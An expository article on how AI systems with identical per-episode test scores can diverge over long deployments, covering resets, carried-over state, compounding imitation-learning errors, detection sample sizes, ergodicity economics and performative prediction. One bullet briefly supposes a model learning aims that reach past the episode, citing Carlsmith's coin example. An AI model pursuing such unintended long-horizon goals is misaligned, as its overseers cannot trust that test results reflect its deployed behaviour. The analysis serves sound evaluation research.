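# When AI behaviors that look the same in one episode diverge over many

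## Episodes, resets and what carries over between them

Most tests of AI systems cover one bounded task at a time, such as answering a question, fixing a bug or finishing a game. The testers record a score, reset everything and start the next trial. In ordinary use, the same systems may run for months without a reset. Files pile up, users form habits, competitors change their prices, and developers train the next version on records of what the last one did. Two systems with equal test scores can therefore produce quite different results over a year of work. This problem occurs in machine learning, software testing and economics, and a few terms are enough to describe it in all three.

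### Basic terms

A *policy* is the rule a system uses to choose what to do, given what it has seen. An email assistant's policy takes in the inbox and any saved notes and produces a draft reply (or, since most such systems choose partly at random, a probability for each possible draft). The policy depends on the assistant's standing instructions as well as the trained model, so the owner can change the policy by rewriting the instructions, even if the model stays the same.

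An *episode* is one bounded run with its own score, such as one customer's conversation with a support chatbot, and someone has to decide where its boundaries go. Carlsmith (2023), in *Two concepts of an "episode"*, distinguishes the "intuitive episode", a natural-seeming unit like a game of chess, from the "incentivized episode", the stretch of time over which training actively pushes a model to optimize. The two can differ. For example, developers may treat each conversation as an episode while their training method also rewards effects on the next conversation. The word ordinarily means the intuitive episode, because that is the unit testers score.

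A *reset* returns the system and its surroundings to a starting state before the next episode. Hierons, in *Using a Minimal Number of Resets when Testing*, defines it as an operation that takes a system from any of its states to the initial state. Opening a new chat window is a familiar example, but it is only a partial reset if the assistant added an entry to the user's calendar an hour ago, because the entry remains. Some states can't be reset without outside help. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot arm that pushes an object out of its own reach and then can't bring it back.

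*Per-episode evaluation* starts each episode from a fresh state and scores it separately. In Inspect, the testing software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, each test sample gets its own sandbox, an isolated environment for running commands, so that samples do not interfere with one another, according to UK AISI's *Sandboxing* page. With per-episode evaluation, testers can run a thousand episodes in parallel, one botched episode does not affect the next, and simple statistics apply because the episodes are independent.

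The *cumulative outcome* is the total or final result of many episodes run in sequence without resets. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a household robot. A tester can put the robot in a messy home and score how well it cleans up, or leave it there and score how clean the home stays over the robot's lifetime. They say a learning algorithm can typically optimize only one of these scores, so the designer has to choose.

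*Carried-over state* is anything one episode leaves behind that affects the next. According to Anthropic's documentation, each session of its coding assistant, Claude Code, begins with an empty context window (the text the model can take in at once), but instruction files written by the user persist, as do notes Claude wrote after earlier corrections. Carried-over state can also be harder to notice. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that wrote a script that fetches contacts ten at a time and stops at 130 records. The script stayed in the home directory, and later tasks reused it along with its hidden limit.

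A little notation makes the relation between these terms exact. Write V(s) for the average score that a policy earns in an episode beginning in state s, where s covers everything relevant, from the files on disk to the mood of the customer. Per-episode evaluation estimates the average of V(s) over fresh starting states. The expected cumulative outcome of n episodes is the average of

V(s₁) + V(s₂) + … + V(sₙ),

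where only s₁ is fresh and every later state depends on what came before. If each of those states has the same distribution as a fresh start, the expected total is simply n times the test score. If not, the test score alone does not determine the total. And if developers retrain the system along the way, V changes too.

Resets also vary in frequency. Sharma and colleagues model them as an outside intervention that has a small probability ε, at each step, of returning the system to a starting state, so the system runs for 1/ε steps on average between interventions. The training setups they considered in 2021 reset every 100 to 1,000 steps, or after a few seconds to a few minutes of unattended operation. A robot that gets human help every few hours or days would have to run for 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps between resets.

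### What "indistinguishable" can mean

When testers report that two systems behaved the same, they may be making any of three claims, each of which fails in a different way over many episodes.

A claim that two policies behave the same may mean that they acted identically in every situation tested. An example from an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on digital circuits shows how such tests can miss a difference. One box has a light and two buttons. Button 0 turns the light off and button 1 turns it on. A second box does the same unless somebody presses button 1 four times in a row. A tester who resets the boxes after every three presses could test for years without seeing a difference. In *Generating a Checking Sequence with a minimum number of reset transitions*, Hierons and Ural treat two machines as equivalent only if every sequence of inputs produces the same outputs from both. They warn that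 resets split a long test into short pieces, which lowers the chance of finding faults that involve extra internal states.

A tester who knows that the box has at most K internal states can visit every state it can reach by trying every sequence of K presses from a fresh start. With two buttons and K = 20, that takes about a million sequences, which is tedious but possible. It is infeasible for an agent that can write files, since a single 1,000-bit note has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible contents. Over many episodes, two systems that behaved the same in testing tend to diverge abruptly. They match until their history brings them to a situation that nobody tried, and from there they may have nothing in common.

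A weaker claim is that the average scores are equal. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes how one training procedure can return many predictors that do equally well on data held back from training but behave very differently in deployment. Developers often treat these predictors as interchangeable. A held-out score supports a claim about average performance on future data from the same distribution, but the fortieth episode in an unbroken sequence may not come from that distribution.

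Suppose two support chatbots each resolve 90% of complaints in testing. The first fails at random, while the second fails on every refund dispute, and these disputes make up a tenth of the test. If customers with unresolved complaints come back, the first chatbot usually succeeds on the second attempt. The second fails on the same refund disputes again, so they fill a growing share of its queue and its success rate falls, even though its policy hasn't changed. Equal average success in testing therefore doesn't guarantee equal success over many episodes when earlier results affect the mix of situations each system faces.

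Finally, the systems may really differ, but by less than the test can detect. The standard yardstick is the minimum detectable effect, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines as the smallest difference an experiment can reliably distinguish from noise. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) sets out the calculation for two agents. The tester picks a significance level (the chance of reporting a difference where none exists, commonly 5%) and a power (the chance of finding a difference that does exist, commonly 80%). In the textbook formula, the number of runs for each agent is then

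n = 2σ²(z₁ + z₂)² / Δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores, Δ is the difference to detect, and the two chosen levels fix z₁ and z₂ (1.96 and 0.84 for the common choices). Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. For two assistants that solve about 90% of their tasks, 1,000 episodes each give a minimum detectable effect of roughly 3.8 percentage points. Telling 90% from 89.5% would take about 58,000 episodes each.

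Comparing rates of rare harms takes many prompts for the same reason. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers one system that responds unsafely to 1% of prompts and another that does so for 0.5%. Even a test that looks for a difference in only one direction needs about 3,679 prompts per system to have an 80% chance of telling them apart. Putting an upper limit on one system's harm rate is easier, and a test too small for the comparison may be large enough for that. Over many episodes, an undetected difference of half a percentage point adds up to 50 extra failures per 10,000 tasks.

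### Five routes to divergence

Systems that match in tests can drift apart by several routes, and more than one may operate at once.

- Small differences accumulate. An agent that wastes one cent more per task than its rival looks the same in any single episode and costs $10,000 more over a million of them.
- State carries over. Files, notes and half-finished changes from one task alter the conditions of the next, for better or worse.
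- Developers retrain the system on data that it influenced. A recommender that shows mostly sports collects mostly clicks on sports, and its next version learns from those clicks.
- People or rivals adapt. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, mention a media outlet whose inflammatory content attracts readers with extreme views and drives moderate ones away, which a recommendation system may register as an improvement in its own performance.
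- The agent has aims that reach past the episode. In Carlsmith's example, trainers reward a model for the gold coins it gathers in ten minutes; the model could learn to maximize coins over those ten minutes or over all time, and both goals might earn the same reward in training.

In accumulation, a fixed gap in V(s) adds up over many episodes. This needs no change in the starting states, so a large enough test of fresh episodes will eventually find the gap. Extra fresh episodes help far less in detecting the other routes, which depend on starting states that a reset removes, a V that retraining has altered, or an opportunity that exists only when the agent's actions have consequences beyond the episode.

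### Two assistants with the same score

Two hypothetical office assistants each solve 90% of their tasks from a fresh start. The first leaves its workspace as it found it, while the second leaves a little clutter after every task, such as duplicate files and outdated notes. Each round of clutter multiplies the second assistant's later chances of success by 0.995, so after k tasks without a reset, its chance of solving the next one is 0.9 × 0.995ᵏ.

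| Tasks already done | Tidy: chance on the next task | Untidy: chance on the next task | Tidy: expected total solved | Untidy: expected total solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 90% | 70% | 45 | 40 |
| 100 | 90% | 55% | 90 | 71 |
| 200 | 90% | 33% | 180 | 114 |

After 200 tasks, the untidy assistant's success rate has fallen to about 33% (0.9 × 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33). Overall, it solves 114 of the 200 tasks, or 57%, because its success rate was higher on the early ones.

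In a test of 1,000 fresh episodes, both assistants score 90%, give or take a percentage point of chance. A million fresh episodes wouldn't separate them either, because their true fresh-start averages are exactly equal. One unbroken run of 200 tasks by each would almost certainly separate them, because the expected totals differ by 66, while chance typically moves that difference by about 8. The assistants behave differently from the first task, but the score doesn't measure that difference. A tester could also have found it by opening the folder after a single episode and seeing the clutter there.

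The factor of 0.995 is an assumption. Real clutter might stop mattering after a while, or a user might clear it out. If someone restored the untidy assistant's workspace after every 20 tasks, it would average about 86%, and many offices would never notice the difference. Some leftovers are also useful, such as a working script that would otherwise have to be written again.

The tidy assistant has a counterpart in robotics. *Leave no Trace*, a 2017 paper on robots that practice without human help, proposes that a robot learn a reset policy as well as a task policy. Whatever state the reset policy starts from, its final states must have the same distribution as the original starting states. An assistant that met this condition after every task would begin its two-hundredth task from the same distribution of states as its first. Its fresh-start score would then hold for the whole sequence, provided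 that its users, its rivals and its training had not changed.

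## How small differences in each episode add up

When episodes do not influence one another, two policies whose average scores differ by ε per episode differ by εN in expected total score over N episodes. A gap that matters over a million episodes is often too small to detect in a test of a few thousand.

### How many episodes it takes to tell two policies apart

Suppose one support chatbot fails in 1% of its conversations and another in 2%. A tester needs about 2,300 conversations with each chatbot to tell them apart, according to the sample-size formula from the previous section with the usual 5% significance and 80% power. Over a million conversations each, the first chatbot fails about 10,000 times and the second about 20,000, and chance typically moves each total by less than 150.

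A cleverer statistical method would not change the size of the test much. To see why, write P(x) and Q(x) for the probability of recording result x in one episode under each policy. The *total variation* distance between them is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

which equals the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any event. Suppose somebody sees one result and has to guess which policy produced it. There are two possible errors, naming Q when the answer is P and naming P when the answer is Q. Under the best possible rule, the chances of these errors add up to 1 − TV. For the chatbots, TV is 0.01, so a guesser who starts from even odds and sees one conversation will be right 50.5% of the time.

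Total variation is awkward to calculate for a long series of episodes, so statisticians often use the *Hellinger distance*, H, instead:

H²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))² = 2 − 2A, where A = Σ √(P(x)Q(x)).

The quantity A is the *Hellinger affinity*. It is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no result in common. When n episodes are independent, the probability of a series of results is the product of the probabilities of the single results. The square roots of these probabilities multiply too, so the sum over all series splits into n factors, each equal to A, and the affinity between the two series is Aⁿ.

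*Likelihood-free hypothesis testing* (2022) uses this property to show that the best guesser's two error chances add up to at least A²ⁿ/2 and at most Aⁿ. For the chatbots, A is about 0.99913. With 100 conversations, any guesser's error chances add up to at least 0.42. With 5,000, the best guesser's error chances add up to less than 0.013.

If two policies succeed with probabilities p and p + ε, and ε is small, then H² is about ε²/(4p(1 − p)). Since Aⁿ is roughly e^(−nH²/2), it falls appreciably only once n reaches the order of 1/H², or equivalently 1/ε². The Hellinger distance therefore determines the number of samples needed, up to a constant factor. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) uses related distances to extend this known result to tests that allow a higher rate of one type of error than of the other.

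Rare failures are a partial exception. If one policy fails twice as often as another, the gap between their failure rates shrinks as failures become rarer, but H² shrinks in proportion to the failure rate rather than to its square. Distinguishing a 0.1% failure rate from a 0.2% rate therefore takes about 23,500 episodes per policy, which is ten times as many as distinguishing 1% from 2%, rather than the hundred times that scaling with the square would require.

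For common failures, though, the 1/ε² rule can make a test larger than the deployment. Suppose a company plans to give a million tasks to an assistant that will solve about 90% of them, and wants to know whether a new version would cause 1,000 extra failures. To detect that gap of 0.1 percentage points with the usual error rates, the company would have to run about 1.4 million test episodes of each version. Statisticians look for pairs like these two versions to prove that a quantity is hard to estimate. *Sample complexity of weak-signal latent-variable models* (2026) describes the method as exhibiting two well-separated parameter values whose observations are nearly indistinguishable.

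### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Sometimes the test contains no failures at all. If a policy fails with probability p in each independent episode, it gets through n episodes without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A tester who has seen n clean episodes can work backwards to the failure rates that remain plausible. At 95% confidence, the tester rules out any rate that would have produced n clean episodes less than 5% of the time. The borderline rate p satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

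After 3,000 tests without a failure, failure rates up to about 0.1% remain plausible. A policy with a 0.1% failure rate would fail about 1,000 times in a million episodes.

| True failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in 3,000 tests | Expected failures in a million episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 1,000 |
| 0.03% | 59% | 300 |
| 0.01% | 26% | 100 |
| 0.001% | 3% | 10 |

Suppose one policy fails in 0.01% of episodes and another in 0.001%. If a tester runs 3,000 episodes of each, there is about a 72% chance that neither will fail, and the tester will then have no reason to prefer either. In use, the first policy will fail ten times as often as the second. Even the second, which had only a 3% chance of failing during the test, is practically certain to fail at least once over a million episodes.

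To show with 95% confidence that a policy will fail no more than once per million episodes on average, a tester needs to run about three million episodes without a failure. In general, showing that a policy will average no more than one failure over a deployment takes a test about three times as long as the deployment. That may be practical for a deployment of a few hundred tasks.

Like any test score, these limits apply only if the deployment resembles the test.

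### When one error leads to more

A small difference can grow faster than linearly if an error makes later errors more likely. Researchers in *imitation learning*, which trains a policy to copy an expert's demonstrations, have worked out how much faster. The simplest method, *behavior cloning*, trains the policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. The theory usually covers steps within one episode, but the same reasoning applies if each step is a whole task in an unbroken sequence.

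Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that a learned policy's actions influence the situations it faces next. A driving policy that drifts toward the edge of the road encounters views that a careful driver never recorded, so it hasn't been trained to respond to them. They showed that the performance gap between the policy and the expert it imitates can therefore grow with the square of the task's length.

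Let ε be the policy's average chance of departing from the expert's action at each step, measured in situations that the expert encounters. Over T steps, the chance that the policy ever departs is at most Tε. Once it has departed, it may make a mistake at every remaining step, which adds at most T mistakes. The expected number of extra mistakes is therefore at most T × Tε = T²ε.

Some policies really do this badly. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which the expected number of mistakes is

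T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹)/(4ε) + ½.

A chain of zeros and ones behaves this way if each slip reverses every later output until the next slip. With ε = 0.1%, the policy averages about 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps, compared with 0.1 if errors were independent. In 1,000 steps it averages about 284 instead of 1. If a tester supplies the correct previous output before each prediction, which amounts to a reset at every step, the policy scores 99.9%, the same as a policy whose errors never spread.

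Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The developers first train a policy on the expert's demonstrations. They then let the policy act, record the situations it gets into, and ask the expert what to do in each. They add these answers to the data, retrain on all of it, and repeat. Eventually the data include situations that the policy's own mistakes lead to, such as being at the edge of the road.

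Suppose the policy departs from the expert with average probability ε in the situations the policy itself encounters, and a single wrong action adds at most u to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterward. The bound then becomes linear in T. Ross and colleagues imagine replacing the expert with the policy one step at a time. Each replacement adds at most u times the chance of a disagreement at that step, so the total extra cost over T steps is at most uTε.

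If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u stays small however long the task lasts. If a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again quadratic in T. For an office assistant, misfiling a document has a small u because somebody can move it back, but deleting the only copy of a client list may disrupt every later task that needs the list.

Later work showed that quadratic growth can sometimes be avoided. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied behavior cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalizes a policy for giving low probability to the expert's action. Developers already use this loss widely, including to train language models. Minimizing it amounts to fitting the distribution of trajectories, which are complete sequences of situations and actions. With n demonstrations, the squared Hellinger distance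 between the learner's trajectory distribution and the expert's is at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n, where |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose among and δ is the chance that the bound fails.

If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the learner's expected shortfall is at most 4R times that squared distance, where R is the largest possible total reward. The length of the task appears in neither formula. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence, the shortfall is guaranteed to be at most about 1.4% of R, whether the task takes ten steps or ten thousand. When every step can earn its own reward, R grows with T, so the shortfall can grow linearly, but no longer quadratically.

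The proof relies on the fact that the learner and the expert follow the same path until their first disagreement. The chance that they ever disagree is therefore the same whichever of them is in control, so demonstrations by the expert are enough to estimate it. The older bound remains correct for anyone who knows only the average error per step. If that average is ε, the chance of departing from the expert at some point in a run of T steps can be as low as ε, if all the errors fall in the same few runs, or as high as Tε, if they are spread over different runs. Foster and colleagues get a better guarantee because they measure departures over the whole run.

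The guarantee requires that the same trained policy, or at least the same parameters, be used at every step, and that the candidate policies include one that matches the expert. With a separate policy for each step, quadratic growth can return, and DAgger can help. If the expert acts partly at random, the number of demonstrations needed may again grow with the square of the task's length, unless mistakes are recoverable.

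In experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game *BeamRider*, Foster and colleagues found that longer runs did not widen the gap between learner and expert. The gap did grow with length in a task that required closing sequences of brackets in the right order, and longer sequences also required a more complex expert policy.

If no candidate policy matches the expert, errors can compound again. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, describe cases in which the best available policy is within squared Hellinger distance ε² of the expert, but the usual training returns one whose squared distance is of order ε²T, up to a ceiling. They prove that any training objective that sums a separate loss for each step can have this problem. A different statistical estimator avoids it in principle but takes too much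 computation to be practical.

This kind of mismatch is common. Rohatgi and colleagues mention small models trained to copy larger ones, and models too limited to represent all the text on the internet. For such a system, a low error rate per step doesn't show whether the total error will grow in proportion to T or much faster. A tester can find out by running whole sequences of different lengths and comparing the totals.

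### Equal averages, different growth

Two policies can also have exactly the same average result in every episode and still end up far apart if each result multiplies what the previous episodes left. For example, suppose two trading agents stake all their capital in every episode. The steady agent multiplies its capital by 1.05 each time. The volatile agent multiplies it by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal chance, which also averages 1.05.

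After 100 episodes, the steady agent has about 131 times its starting capital. In a typical run, the volatile agent has 50 gains and 50 losses. Each pair of one gain and one loss multiplies its capital by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so it ends with 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of its starting capital.

The volatile agent's expected capital still grows 131-fold, the same as the steady agent's, because a few lucky runs end with enormous gains. Only about 14% of its runs end above their starting point, and about 1% beat the steady agent. The agents would not diverge this way if each began every episode with a fresh $100 and banked the result. Both would then gain about $50,000 over 10,000 episodes, and the volatile agent's total would typically vary by around $4,500.

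When gains and losses multiply, Kelly's criterion, a betting rule from 1956, is to maximize the expected logarithm of wealth, which is the same as maximizing its long-run growth rate. If the volatile agent could choose its stake, it would follow this rule by risking a quarter of its capital each time. A win would then multiply the total by 1.125 and a loss by 0.9, and after 100 episodes the agent would typically be 86% richer.

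The physicist Ole Peters has built a broader critique of economics on the same example. London Mathematical Laboratory's *Ergodicity Economics* calls a process *ergodic* if its expected value equals its average over a long time in a single run. The volatile agent's wealth is not ergodic, because its expected value rises by 5% per round while a single long run loses about 5% per round. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, argue that people should judge gambles by growth over time, since no individual can collect the average over many parallel lives. On their account, the logarithm comes from the multiplying process, without any assumption about psychology.

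The same issue arises in reinforcement learning, which usually trains AI agents to maximize expected total reward. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, argue that this is a poor objective for anyone who cares how one deployed agent performs over a long, non-ergodic run. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023) warns that such training may produce policies with a negative long-term growth rate.

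Many economists reject the critique. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, makes no assumption about ergodicity. In the theory, each possible outcome has a subjective value, its utility, and the best choice is the one with the highest expected utility, even for a decision that a person makes only once. Declining the volatile gamble can be the best choice under this theory without any appeal to time. Collins, in *ergodicity economics a primer*, gives the example of someone who has $100 and values wealth by its logarithm. For this person, the gamble has an expected utility of 4.55, less than the 4.61 from keeping the money.

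Doctor and colleagues also give a case where maximizing growth seems plainly wrong. A person with $10,000 must choose between two processes that run for three rounds. The first divides wealth by 1,000 in every round and leaves less than half a cent. The second multiplies wealth by 10 in each round, except for a 1 in 10,000 chance of multiplying it by 10^(−200,000), which leaves practically nothing. Almost everyone would choose the second, which has a more than 99.9% chance of ending with $10 million. But its average growth rate is lower, because growth is averaged on a logarithmic scale, where the unlikely disaster has a very large weight.

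Peters's side answers that expected utility theory does not explain why a person should have one utility function rather than another, whereas the dynamics supply one. In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, Peters and Adamou (2018) claim that people who maximize expected utility will lose utility over time unless their utility function matches the dynamics. For example, someone who values every dollar equally will accept the volatile gamble every time and almost certainly end up poor. An economist can respond that this person likes long shots, so the disagreement is partly about whether such a preference is a mistake.

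The dispute over Peters's theory is also partly about evidence. Meder and colleagues gave volunteers about $150 and had them choose between gambles in 312 rounds, once with outcomes that were added to or subtracted from their money and once with outcomes that multiplied it. The volunteers were more cautious when the outcomes multiplied their money, as Peters's theory predicts. Doctor and colleagues think this may be because people find multiplying gambles harder to judge. They also object that the analysis treated each round as a separate choice with its own payout, although the volunteers received only a final sum.

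Ford and Kay (2023) later argued in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty* that no general theory of risky choice can leave psychology out. Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023) replied that the two theories make different predictions and that recent laboratory experiments favor theirs. The objection from Doctor and colleagues still counts against growth as a universal rule, because their gamble lasts only three rounds and so has no long run in which growth rates could decide the outcome.

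A tester of the two trading agents doesn't need to settle this dispute, because both sides accept the arithmetic. The difference between the agents is hidden only if the tester looks at the average multiplier. If the tester records the multiplier itself, one episode is enough to tell them apart, because the steady agent always produces 1.05 and the volatile agent never does. The Hellinger affinity between them is therefore zero.

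The gamble that Doctor and colleagues describe would be much harder to catch, because the disastrous loss happens only once in 10,000 rounds on average. A test of 3,000 rounds would miss it about 74% of the time and record only tenfold gains. An agent that went on to play 10,000 rounds would have a 63% chance of losing practically everything at least once.

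## Systems that change the data they later receive

The trading agents in the previous section faced the same odds in every round, whatever they had done before. Many deployed systems, by contrast, affect the data they later receive. When a traffic app predicts that a road will be clear, drivers take it and fill it. When a video site predicts that people will watch a video for a long time, it puts the video near the top of the page, and more people watch it. Developers later retrain these systems on records of what people did, so each version learns partly from the effects of the one before. Krueger and colleagues call a change in a system's inputs caused by its own behavior auto-induced distributional shift.

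### Predictions that influence their own target

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that statistics could never make economic forecasting reliable, because any authoritative forecast would change the economy it described. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, recount the reply that Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, gave in 1954. Suppose a candidate's share of the vote varies with the published forecast, without sudden jumps. The actual share can't be lower than a forecast of 0% or higher than a forecast of 100%, so at least one forecast must equal the share it produces. A forecast can therefore come true even though it sways voters.

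Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, brought this problem into machine learning. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Standard theory assumes that data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a *distribution map*, D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that results when developers deploy a model with parameters θ. A model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

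PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ),

where the loss ℓ measures how badly the model does on a data point z.

Developers rarely know D(θ), so they usually retrain. They deploy a model, collect new data, choose the parameters with the lowest average loss on that data, and repeat. A model is *performatively stable* if this procedure returns the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model has lower performative risk.

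Perdomo and colleagues use a coin example to show that a stable model need not be optimal. To put numbers on their example, suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time when the published prediction of heads is 50%, and each percentage point added to the prediction raises the chance of heads by 0.2 points. A prediction of 75% is stable because it produces a 75% chance of heads. But the prediction that minimizes expected squared error is about 83%.

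| | Stable prediction | Optimal prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of heads | 75% | 83% |
| Actual chance once published | 75% | 77% |
| Error on records made under the stable prediction | 0.1875 | 0.1944 |
| Error on the data it brings about | 0.1875 | 0.1833 |

A tester who compared the two predictions on past records would choose the stable one. In use, the other does better because its exaggeration makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish *learning*, fitting current data better, from *steering*, pushing the data toward something easier to predict. Retraining involves only learning, since it takes the latest data as given. They compare stable points to echo chambers because the data a stable model produces never provide evidence against it, even if a better model exists.

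### When retraining converges

Suppose a video site predicts viewing time with a single number, θ. People watch for 10 + aθ minutes on average, because the site promotes a video more when θ is higher. Under squared error the best prediction is the average of the latest data, so each retraining sets

θₜ₊₁ = 10 + aθₜ.

| Rounds of retraining | θ if a = 0.5 | θ if a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
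| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 21 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 33.1 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 61.1 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 159.4 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 572.7 |

Developers can't distinguish the two sites using data from the first deployment, however much they collect. When θ = 0, the influence a has no effect, so people watch for 10 minutes on both sites and the first retrained model is the same. The difference appears only after the developers deploy that model and viewing time rises to 15 minutes on one site and 21 on the other. Testing each new model on the latest records wouldn't reveal a problem in any later round, because the new θ always equals the average of those records.

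The stable point is θ* = 10/(1 − a), and the distance from it after t rounds is aᵗ times the starting distance. With a = 0.5, the stable point is 20 and the distance halves every round. With a = 1.1, the stable point is −100 and the distance grows by 10% every round. If a is negative, as it might be for traffic predictions, θ overshoots the stable point in alternating directions. It eventually settles if a = −0.5, but swings between 10 and 0 forever if a = −1.

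Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which depends on three quantities:

- The *sensitivity*, ε, limits how much the data respond to the model. If the parameters change by some distance, the data distribution moves by at most ε times that distance. (The measure is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into another.)
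- The *smoothness*, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the data or parameters change.
- The *strong convexity*, γ, is the least upward curvature of the loss. A loss with high curvature has a sharply defined minimum.

If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable point, and each round multiplies the distance from that point by at most εβ/γ. This is because a change in the deployed parameters shifts the data, which changes the slope of the average loss by at most εβ times the size of the parameter change. Since the loss has curvature of at least γ, its minimum then moves by at most εβ/γ times the size of the parameter change. In the video example, β and γ both equal 2 and ε is the size of a, so retraining converges if a is between −1 and 1. Perdomo and colleagues also show that every stable point is within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L limits how fast the loss changes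 with the data.

Without the curvature, even a tiny influence can prevent convergence. Suppose a model has one parameter θ, between −1 and 1, and its loss is yθ, where the outcome y equals ε times the previous θ for some small positive ε. If the previous θ was positive, y is positive and retraining sets θ to −1. The next y is then negative, so retraining sets θ to 1, and θ keeps alternating between these two values. The losses used to train neural networks aren't convex in the networks' parameters, so the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence for most current AI systems.

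Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a lender, starting from records of 18,357 people. The simulated applicants adjusted three of their ten recorded features, such as their number of open credit lines, to lower their predicted risk. These adjustments did not affect whether they would repay. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the adjustments were small, but never settled when they were large.

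### Large influence and stable signals

The influence of real platforms is often too large for this theorem. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what retraining does in that case. In his model, the average outcome for an item x is

αf*(x) + βh(x),

where h is the deployed prediction and β, in this formula, is the strength of its influence. The function f* is the *stable signal*, a part of the outcome that the model doesn't affect, such as the quality of a video.

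Hardt's remedy is *regularization*, a penalty on large predictions that developers normally use to prevent overfitting. With a penalty of strength δ, each retraining divides the new prediction by 1 + δ, and the sequence converges if β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. On the video site with a = 1.1, a penalty of δ = 0.2 makes θ converge to 100, while δ = 0.5 makes it converge to 25. The developers' choice of penalty therefore affects the level that the predictions reach, but not the relative sizes of different items' predictions.

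Suppose people would watch one video for 10 minutes and another for 5 without promotion, but the site starts with predictions of 0 for the better video and 60 for the worse one. Without a penalty, the worse video's lead keeps growing. With δ = 0.2, the better video overtakes it in the tenth round, and the predictions approach 100 and 50.

If only the ranking matters, developers can instead rescale all the predictions to a fixed overall size after every round. Hardt proves that this recovers the direction of the stable signal for any positive β, unless the first model points in exactly the opposite direction. If φ is the angle between the predictions and the signal, each round multiplies tan(φ/2) by at most β/(α + β). When display ranking accounts for 90% of clicks and quality for 10%, that bound is 0.9, so tan(φ/2) halves in about seven rounds or fewer.

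These guarantees about rankings hold only if the influence is equally strong for every item. Hardt also analyzes unequal influence, under which convergence no longer ensures a good ranking. Suppose one video has a signal of 10 and an influence of 0.2, while a more sensational one has a signal of 8 and an influence of 0.6. Without a penalty, their predictions settle at 12.5 and 20, so the video with the weaker signal ranks first.

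Hardt's analysis also gives a quick way to measure the influence. In the unpenalized video example, the first three values of θ are 0, 10 and 15 on one site and 0, 10 and 21 on the other. Dividing the second change by the first gives the two values of a, 5/10 = 0.5 and 11/10 = 1.1. If the signal and the influence stay constant, two rounds of retraining are therefore enough to predict θ after the twentieth. If either drifts, the ratio no longer isolates the influence.

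### Training on generated text

Language models are in a similar loop, because they write some of the text that later models learn from. In Hardt's version, P* is the distribution of next words in good human text, Pₜ is the distribution that the current model produces, and λ is the fraction of the next training set that the current model wrote. With unlimited data, retraining reproduces the training mixture exactly, so

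Pₜ₊₁ − P* = λ(Pₜ − P*).

Even if 90% of the text is synthetic, the error falls by a tenth each round and is below 10% of its starting value after 22 rounds. The error still falls toward zero if the human share shrinks over time, provided it shrinks slowly enough. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet this condition, but with shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its starting value.

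Convergence is much slower if developers also keep all the text from earlier rounds. If human writing makes up 10% of each addition, the error after t rounds eventually falls in proportion to t^(−0.1), so halving it takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed.

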